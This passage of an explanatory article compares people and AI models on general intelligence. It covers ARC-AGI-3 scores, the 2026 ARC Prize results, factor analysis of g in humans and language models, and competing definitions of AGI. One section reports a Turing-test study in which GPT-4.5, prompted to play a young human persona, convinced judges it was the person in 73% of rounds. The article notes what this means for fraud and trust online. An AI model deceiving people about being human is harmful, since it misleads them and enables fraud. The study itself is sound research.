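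The foundation had good reason to resist elaborate harnesses, because a harness can contain its designers' own insight into particular games. In its early tests, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such insight, since they are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products. Chollet accepted developers' own settings as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost, although he told The Decoder that they created "a potential parity issue".

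### Whether Astra's gain was a step

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and had said much the same of o3. The description fits the scores, but the scoring formula magnifies progress, so two moderate-sounding improvements can multiply a score by 20. A model that completes the first two levels of a five-level game with twice as many actions as the median person scores 5%. If it completes all five levels, still using twice as many actions, it scores 25%, and if it then becomes as efficient as the median person, it scores 100%.

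The way models succeed may be closer to a real threshold. ARC Prize found "a more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as people. It had expected models that solved a game to need many more actions than people did. This pattern resembles the two clusters in the experiments with random seeds, but those networks were all trained for the same task. The games differ in difficulty, so a gradually improving model could pass their thresholds one at a time.

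Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The comparison leaves out people who failed the level, which makes it stricter. But it also favours Astra, because limited sessions and a bonus for each finished game gave people a reason to save time, and trying a key is often quicker than thinking about it. Thinking for longer does not lower a model's score.

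Astra also cost much more than people, who would still have been well ahead if efficiency included money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covers all 55. The 62.7% run cost more, $26,098, because Astra repeated so much of its thinking. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games all use the same small grid and have fixed rules and definite goals, while problems outside the test are often open-ended. Under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games sample only a narrow range of skills.

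In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 81.7% and 83.9%, but they scored 2.55% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap. Even so, a model can be good at inferring rules from a page of examples and very bad at finding rules through its own actions.

### The competition results of December 2026

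ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can invent new ideas.

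Competitors have to publish their solutions, and the winning ones can run without an internet connection, so these results are more informative about method than the commercial models' scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card for the games. The entry used files to store useful code, confirmed rules and guesses it had rejected, and did not adjust the model's parameters on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

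Another entry used a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This was higher than the 2025 winner's score on the private puzzles, though nobody would call the network generally intelligent. A program built for one kind of puzzle can score well without being able to do much else. The same score is better evidence of general ability when it comes from a model that can also write essays and prove theorems, if nobody trained it specially for the test.

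### A Turing test with GPT-4.5

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports the results of running this test with 284 participants, who were students at the University of California, San Diego, and workers recruited online. In each round, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then chose which one they thought was human. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

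Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of its rounds, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. When the researchers told the models only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its rounds and Llama won 38%.

GPT-4.5's ability to reason was the same with both prompts, so the persona must account for the 37-point difference. The results of two older systems make it harder still to treat the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o, which had no persona, won 21% of its rounds. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranges the user's words according to simple rules, won 23%, even though GPT-4o can solve problems that ELIZA cannot represent.

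Another objection is that the judges were not experts and had little time. Many made small talk or asked about feelings and daily life, where a convincing style matters more than reasoning. Longer conversations with trained judges would be a harder test, but they would still test imitation. The result shows that a language model can pass for a person in a short chat, which has consequences for fraud and for trust online, but it gives little information about how well GPT-4.5 reasons.

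### Rules for a fair comparison

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, set out rules for comparing people with machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Performance is what a person or machine does on a particular test, and competence is the underlying ability. A child who knows the answer but cannot hear the question performs badly despite having the competence. Psychologists routinely look for such obstacles when they test infants and animals, and Firestone argued that they should do the same with machines.

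Firestone advised giving machines the limits that people have, or giving people the limits that machines have. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns that look like static to people. This does not necessarily mean that the networks see completely differently from people, because people describe the patterns in their own words, while a network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer, the participants did much better than chance. Firestone recommended using different tests of the same ability where identical conditions would be unfair to one side.

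Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found a case in which people seem to have failed when tested under the same conditions as a language model. His paper *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022) concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys" and not with the nearer "man". Earlier researchers had found that people did better than language models on the hardest sentences. But the people had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had to continue each sentence with no preparation.

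When Lampinen gave a large language model a short prompt with instructions and a few examples, it did better than the people had and handled sentences nested more deeply than any that people had been tested on. His reanalysis of the human data showed that people might have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first encountered them. The original experiments had therefore compared trained people with untrained models, and the apparent difference in grammatical ability was largely due to the training.

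Human players of ARC-AGI-3 could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter comes closer than the standard harness to the conditions under which people played. The conditions still differ, because the models received the screen as text, and most people would struggle to play from a page of 4,096 numbers. The standard harness instead measures how well a model decides what to write down for later, and is useful for comparing models under the same restrictions.

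These rules matter more for interpreting failures than successes. If Astra completes an unfamiliar game using a harness that contains no knowledge of it, then Astra with that harness can learn the game, whatever happens under other conditions. A failure is informative about an ability only after testers have removed obstacles unrelated to that ability. The scores below 1% in March 2026 were therefore good evidence that models performed badly with the standard harness, but much weaker evidence that they could not learn the games.

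## Statistical evidence for a general ability in people and in models

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about equally well on ARC-AGI-2 but very differently on ARC-AGI-3. If abilities were usually this unconnected, a model would have separate skills but no general ability. More than a century ago, psychologists asked whether people have a general ability, and tried to find out by studying how scores on different tests correlate. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same methods to language models.

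### How psychologists extract g

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even if the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained this. Later research has confirmed the pattern many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many cultures, and even in orangutans, dogs and deer.

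Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for such correlations. If there is only one factor, a person's score on test i is

x_i = λ_i·g + e_i

where scores are in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ_i is how strongly the test depends on g, and e_i covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. Two tests should then correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.48.

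Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. Here it gives every test the same weight. Each row of the table adds up to 2.5, which is the first component's eigenvalue, or the variance it accounts for. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, and the other three are 0.5 each. The first component therefore accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the variance. If the four tests were unrelated, it would still account for 25%.

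Factor analysis gives a lower figure for the same table because it counts only the variance that the tests share. Each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and its square is 0.5, so g explains 50% of the variance. The first component's share also depends on the number of tests, and would be only 52.5% if 20 tests all correlated at 0.5. Percentages from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same method and similar numbers of tests. Ilić and Gignac give 40–50% as the usual share for g in people, and Krakauer (2026) gives 40–60% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

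Krakauer, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on emergence, notes that g helps predict people's education, job performance and health. Values of g from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so g does not depend much on which tests psychologists choose. But g leaves a lot unexplained. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one will, on average, score only one above it on the other.

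The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, named after three psychologists, describes what lies between g and the individual tests. It has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Ilić and Gignac list seven of the broad abilities as the most prominent:

| Broad ability | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Finding the missing piece of an unfamiliar pattern |
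| Comprehension and knowledge | Defining words |
| Quantitative knowledge | Solving arithmetic problems |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a passage |
| Short-term memory | Repeating a series of digits |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind |
| Processing speed | Judging a shape that appears very briefly |

### Three explanations for the same correlations

Krakauer distinguishes between psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, and psychological g, a single thing in the mind that causes them. Positive correlations among the scores show that the summary is good but not that the scores have a single cause, because at least two other explanations would produce exactly the same correlations.

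Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests could correlate without a general ability because they draw on overlapping sets of mental elements. If the mind has a great many independent elements and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about half of their elements and correlate at about 0.5, although no element takes part in every test.

In 2016 Kovacs and Conway proposed a modern version, process overlap theory. They argued that many kinds of task use attention and other control processes, while other processes are specific to words, numbers or shapes. The control processes can act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the instructions will fail both a word problem and a shape problem, however good they are with words or shapes. On this account, g results from the overlap rather than causing it.

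Several findings fit this theory. Tests of fluid reasoning are usually the best indicators of g. Gignac has estimated that fluid intelligence shares close to 60% of its variance with working memory, which depends heavily on attention. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate most strongly in groups with low IQs, as one would expect of a bottleneck. But someone who believes in a single cause can also accept all of these findings, for example by identifying g with fluid reasoning.

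The other explanation is mutualism. Han van der Maas, who had studied stage transitions in children, and his colleagues proposed it in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out independent and help one another to grow, as when a good vocabulary makes it easier to follow a mathematics lesson. In a simple version, each ability ends up at

x_i = K_i + m·(sum of the other abilities)

where K_i is the level it would have reached alone and m is the strength of the help. With four abilities, independent and equally variable values of K, and m = 0.16, the adult abilities correlate at 0.5. That is the same table again, and nothing in the model corresponds to g.

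The evidence for mutualism is mixed. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported the results of testing 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. However, Gignac found in 2014 that g was about as strong in young children as in adults, whereas it should get stronger as children grow up if abilities become linked by helping one another.

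### One factor or several in language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on language models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to do so, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using models from before GPT-4. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to forecast scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examines what ten popular benchmarks have in common. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared leading models released between June 2024 and March 2026.

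| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Amin | 9 | 3 | 82% |

Ranking models separately on each benchmark seems to imply that each benchmark measures a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this "the naive assumption of many leaderboards", and the results of all six studies contradict it. The studies' percentages differ partly because of their methods, since the two highest come from component analyses of only a few tests.

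Burnell and colleagues stand out because they found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, and concluded that the abilities of language models are not a single thing. But the average correlation between their tests was still 0.56, and the correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. There could therefore still be a general factor above the three, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which is not surprising with only 29 language models, although a second statistical method produced much the same groups of tests.

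Their reasoning factor depended heavily on two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. These models scored 3.6 and 3.1, while the next best model scored 1.0. The original GPT-3, listed with the same number of parameters, scored about zero. If the factor measures reasoning, changes in training produced a large gain without an increase in size, well before the first reasoning models. But two unusual models can strongly influence a factor in so small a sample.

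Ilić and Gignac expected to find four of the broad human abilities in language models: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The four-part model did not work, and apart from the general factor they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. Their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the usual figure for people.

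Part of this difference is due to the tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and three sets of knowledge questions correlated almost perfectly. Many of the tests were very long, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.55 to 0.60 for the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test. None of the 12 tests covered visual processing, short-term memory or speed. Many models on the website that supplied the data were modified copies of others, and the researchers removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names. The 591 models may therefore be less independent than 591 people would be.

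Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute within each family of models:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

Here S is a model's score on the component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for its family. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount of general ability, with no sign of a jump. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. The researchers also placed models from many families on one scale, which gave them far more data points than any single family could. On this scale, several abilities that others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the researchers could predict its later part from small models.

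They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over several steps, using only GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks and results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This counts against the claim that GPT-4 differed in kind, at least for those tasks, because its ability as an agent followed from its other scores in the same way as in weaker models. It does not show whether those other scores had risen gradually.

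### Whether leading models still improve together

Developers now train models for particular kinds of work, so the general factor might have weakened. Amin compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten developers, the scores had a correlation of 0.72. Nine models also had scores on a third test, Humanity's Last Exam, and for these models the first component of the three tests accounted for 82% of the variance.

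Leading models' scores on these tests were therefore still rising together in early 2026. The evidence is limited because it covers only nine models and developers reported most of the scores themselves. The link is also loose, since Amin's formula predicts a model's science score from its programming score only to within about 16 points either way. Google's models tended to do better in science than predicted from their programming scores, and Anthropic's tended to do worse. All the models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

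Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker general component, which accounts for about half of the variance, in a larger and more varied set of benchmarks created since 2023. The second component was barely larger than expected by chance. It gave positive weight to tasks that involve operating a computer and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

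*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also reports one dominant component, which explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to two others larger than chance would produce. A test's subject seems to matter surprisingly little. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

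### Size, release date and training

Some of what looks like general ability in these studies is an effect of model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed scores on 19 tasks from BIG-bench. After controlling for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue, which would be 19 if all the tasks correlated perfectly, fell from 11.7 to 9.3. A sizeable general factor remained, but the number of parameters is only part of scale, and differences in training data could account for some of that factor.

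Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. When Kearns included model size in the analysis and corrected for the bunching of scores near 0% and 100%, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the correction alone gave almost the same result, so including size does not explain why the dominant factor broke up.

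Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each of five benchmarks were rising and subtracted that trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it was not due to newer models being better.

Krakauer also compared models from the same period and found that the share fell from 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to use different designs and methods. Each of these periods had only seven models, too few to be confident about the difference. Only four models from the period after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, had the necessary scores, and Krakauer acknowledges that four cannot establish a second factor.

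Subtracting a general component from test scores pushes down the correlations between what remains, which weakens another of Krakauer's arguments. Krakauer did this with the five tests, found an average correlation of −0.24, and concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But if all the tests have equal weights, what remains must add up to zero for each model, so a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. For five tests, the expected average is −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. The pattern within these correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still went together with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with writing short programs.

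The analysis also gives each model a general score, which Krakauer scaled from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100. The largest of the three increases is from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which matches people's impression of GPT-4, though later models had less room to improve on the same five tests.

The evidence from models is also harder to interpret because developers decide what their models learn. They all train on much the same internet text, and they work on many abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability makes models better at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each of them.

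Epoch considers its second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It proposes looking for a test of something unusual that models have not seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. A more direct experiment, possible with models but hardly with people, would be to train copies of one network on different skills and measure which other skills improve.

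### How comparing similar models shrinks the factor

The strength of a general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose that a model's score on each of four tests is the sum of its general ability and a separate part for that test, and that each separate part has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of v in the sample, any two tests correlate at v/(v + 1).

| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between tests | Share of the first component |
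|---|---|---|
| 2 (very different models) | 0.8 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 (similar models) | 0.2 | 40% |

General ability affects the scores in the same way in every row, and only the choice of models changes. Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from models with about 100 million parameters to one with 238 billion. A human sample with a similarly wide range of ability might have to include both toddlers and professors, and its general factor would also be very strong. The finding that g explains more variance in models than in people is therefore not evidence that models have a more general kind of intelligence.

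The effect appears in Amin's data. For 28 of the models, the correlation between the programming and science scores is about 0.71. It falls to about 0.35 among the 15 that scored at least 70% on the programming test, and to about 0.44 among the other 13. With two tests, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2, so it drops from 86% for the whole group to 68% and 72% in the two subgroups. The same effect could explain part of the decline that Krakauer found, since models that all score near the top of a test differ less from one another.

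### What correlations say about a single model

A correlation depends on how models differ from the group's average, not on how high that average is. Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent on a mathematics test, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 percent on a planning test. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance, but all four models are bad at planning. If the four models were instead identical and excellent at everything, their scores would show no general factor, because there would be no differences to explain.

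Factor analysis therefore cannot detect an uneven profile that all models share. It also cannot show that any particular model has broad ability, which Bubeck claimed for GPT-4. Evidence for that has to come from how high a model scores on many different kinds of task. The factor does suggest that a model that beats its rivals on several tests will probably beat them on another of the same sort. This may not hold for a new kind of test, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores of Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 show.

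### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

Comparing people with models on one scale requires measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same underlying ability can expect the same score. In factor analysis, the score on a test is

x = τ + λ·f + e

where f is the ability, τ is the score expected when f is zero, and e is everything else. For a fair comparison, τ and λ have to be the same for people and models.

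Suppose that people's scores on a reasoning test average 50 + 10f, while models average 80 + 10f because they have trained on many similar questions. A model with an f of zero would score as well as a person with an f of 3, who is three standard deviations above the human average. We could not detect this difference from the correlations among the models' scores, since adding 30 points to every score does not change them. If λ also differed, the test scores might depend mainly on reasoning in people and on memory in models.

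To check for invariance, researchers would have to give the same tests to large groups of people and models and see whether the same values of τ and λ fit both. None of the factor studies described here tested people alongside the models. Ilić and Gignac point out that mathematics is among the best indicators of the general factor in both people and models, but the reasons could be different.

The same types of matrix problem in Webb and colleagues' test tended to be hard for students and for GPT-3, as one would expect if the test measured the same ability in both. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, only the models' scores fell, so at least one of the two versions must measure something different in GPT-4 than in people. An IQ score for a language model ranks the model among people, so it relies on invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in both. The AGI score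 that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, which applies the broad abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to machines, also relies on invariance.

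## Definitions of general intelligence applied to a person and to a model

An IQ score or an AGI score for a language model depends on a definition of what it measures, which researchers disagree about. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). The next month, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers considering much the same models argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence "by reasonable standards".

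Some of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as one thing. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A useful check is to apply each definition to both an ordinary adult and a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra. If the adult doesn't meet the definition, it requires something other than the general intelligence people have.

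### The psychologists' statement of 1994

Bubeck and his colleagues took their definition from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement that Linda Gottfredson drafted for the Wall Street Journal. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Under this definition, intelligence is more than book learning and skill at taking tests.

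The source is controversial. Gottfredson wrote the statement during the dispute over Herrnstein and Murray's book *The Bell Curve*, which critics accused of relying on pseudoscience. Only a few of its 25 points concern what intelligence is. Others assert that average IQ differs between racial groups, that genes could partly explain the differences, and that IQ tests are not biased against black Americans.

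Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign the statement, and gave them a few days to reply and no chance to revise the text. Of the 100 who replied, 52 signed, including Carroll and Cattell of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Four of those who declined rejected the concept of general intelligence, while others accepted the content but disliked the presentation or feared the consequences of signing. Signatures collected this quickly are weak evidence of a consensus. But one can accept the statement's list of abilities without accepting its claims about race.

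The statement's test is an IQ test, which ranks people against one another. An ordinary adult scores around 100, and there is no pass mark for having intelligence. If one uses the list of abilities as a checklist instead, GPT-6 Astra does well on most of it, but it is doubtful whether Astra learns from experience. It can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but playing does not change its parameters, so it can use those rules in a later session only if software has saved them. The statement does not specify whether a system needs every ability on the list to count as intelligent.

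### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that covered human intelligence and any other kind in the same way. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, with total rewards limited to 1.
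- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, for a weighted total of about 0.116. Agent B earns 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of about 0.103. A is therefore more intelligent on this measure, although B has the higher unweighted average reward.

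Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. One possible objection is that a hospital ward has almost no weight in the sum because it takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses. Yet a doctor's work on the ward reveals much more about the doctor's intelligence than playing that game would.

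Legg and Hutter also wanted their definition to work as a practical test, but it does not. No program can calculate K for every environment, and K's value depends on the programming language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. Neither an ordinary adult nor GPT-6 Astra has an exact score. Both would presumably score above zero and below AIXI, the theoretical ideal agent from which Legg and Hutter derived the measure.

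### Efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how different the new tasks are from the practice. He based the ARC tests on this definition. He considers skill only an output of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill in a system with enough practice or built-in knowledge. If one player reaches a certain standard of chess after 200 games and another after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but the first needed a hundred-thousandth of the practice.

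An ordinary adult does well by Chollet's standard, partly because he chose people as the reference. He argues that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give the AI starting knowledge similar to people's.

How efficiently GPT-6 Astra learns depends on whether its training counts as practice. In unfamiliar games it usually needed fewer moves than the median person who succeeded. If its training text is included, it is very inefficient, since no person could read that much. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and would learn better. However, part of a model's training could be compared to evolution, which gave people their own starting knowledge. There is no agreed rule for dividing training into priors and experience.

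*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) supports Chollet's approach with an example from schools, where people tend to apply the word "gifted" to fast learners rather than to "walking encyclopedias". But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning, even if efficient learning is a sign of it. For example, a retired engineer who never learns another skill is still intelligent.

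*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) deals with this case by separating a stock from a flow. The stock is the useful structure that a system has built up. The flow is

efficiency = structure gained / energy dissipated while learning

Like the engineer, a model that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its current efficiency is zero, but it keeps its stock of structure and can still act intelligently.

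### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody can assess this, because a test would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. The definition also doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. In addition, the economic value of a task falls once machines do it cheaply, so their success can shrink the share of the economy that counts towards meeting the definition.

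Even an exceptional adult does not meet this definition, because it compares one kind of system with the whole workforce. A good surgeon, for example, cannot also outperform electricians, translators and accountants.

GPT-6 Astra has not been shown to pass. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the scores that OpenAI reported, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Such tests cover a small part of paid work, and when Epoch gave leading models some of its own work, none met its standard for employees. Greg Brockman of OpenAI nevertheless said of AGI that September, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that he gave no definition, test or threshold.

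### Levels set by percentile

In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares to the official levels of driving automation. The scheme rates a system's performance, or depth, separately from its generality, or breadth. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describe most of the levels:

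| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a virtuoso but narrow system.

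The phrase "skilled adults" makes the standard much harder to meet than it sounds. A typical accountant is near the 50th percentile of accountants, but far below it among programmers and translators. A general system has to reach that percentile on most tasks, so hardly anyone would qualify even as competent. An ordinary adult is probably at the emerging level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that, under this scheme, AI systems of about 2024 were also at the emerging level. Newer models would do better, but their level depends on the list of tasks. A model at the 99th percentile on 45% of the tasks and the 30th on the rest would still be at the emerging level, while a model at the 50th percentile on 55% of the tasks would be competent.

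According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five grades instead. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticises existing efforts for covering only part of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

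### Ten areas and an uneven profile

The most detailed definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues based their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues left out six of the theory's broad abilities, which are physical or sensory, and built ten areas from the rest. Each area is worth 10%, and 100% means AGI.

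| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning on new problems. This fits badly with Bubeck's account, although the scoring is coarse. Deduction, for example, is worth only two points, so a model can partly succeed and still score zero. In other studies, GPT-4 did better than chance on altered problems. A third of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from higher scores for seeing and hearing.

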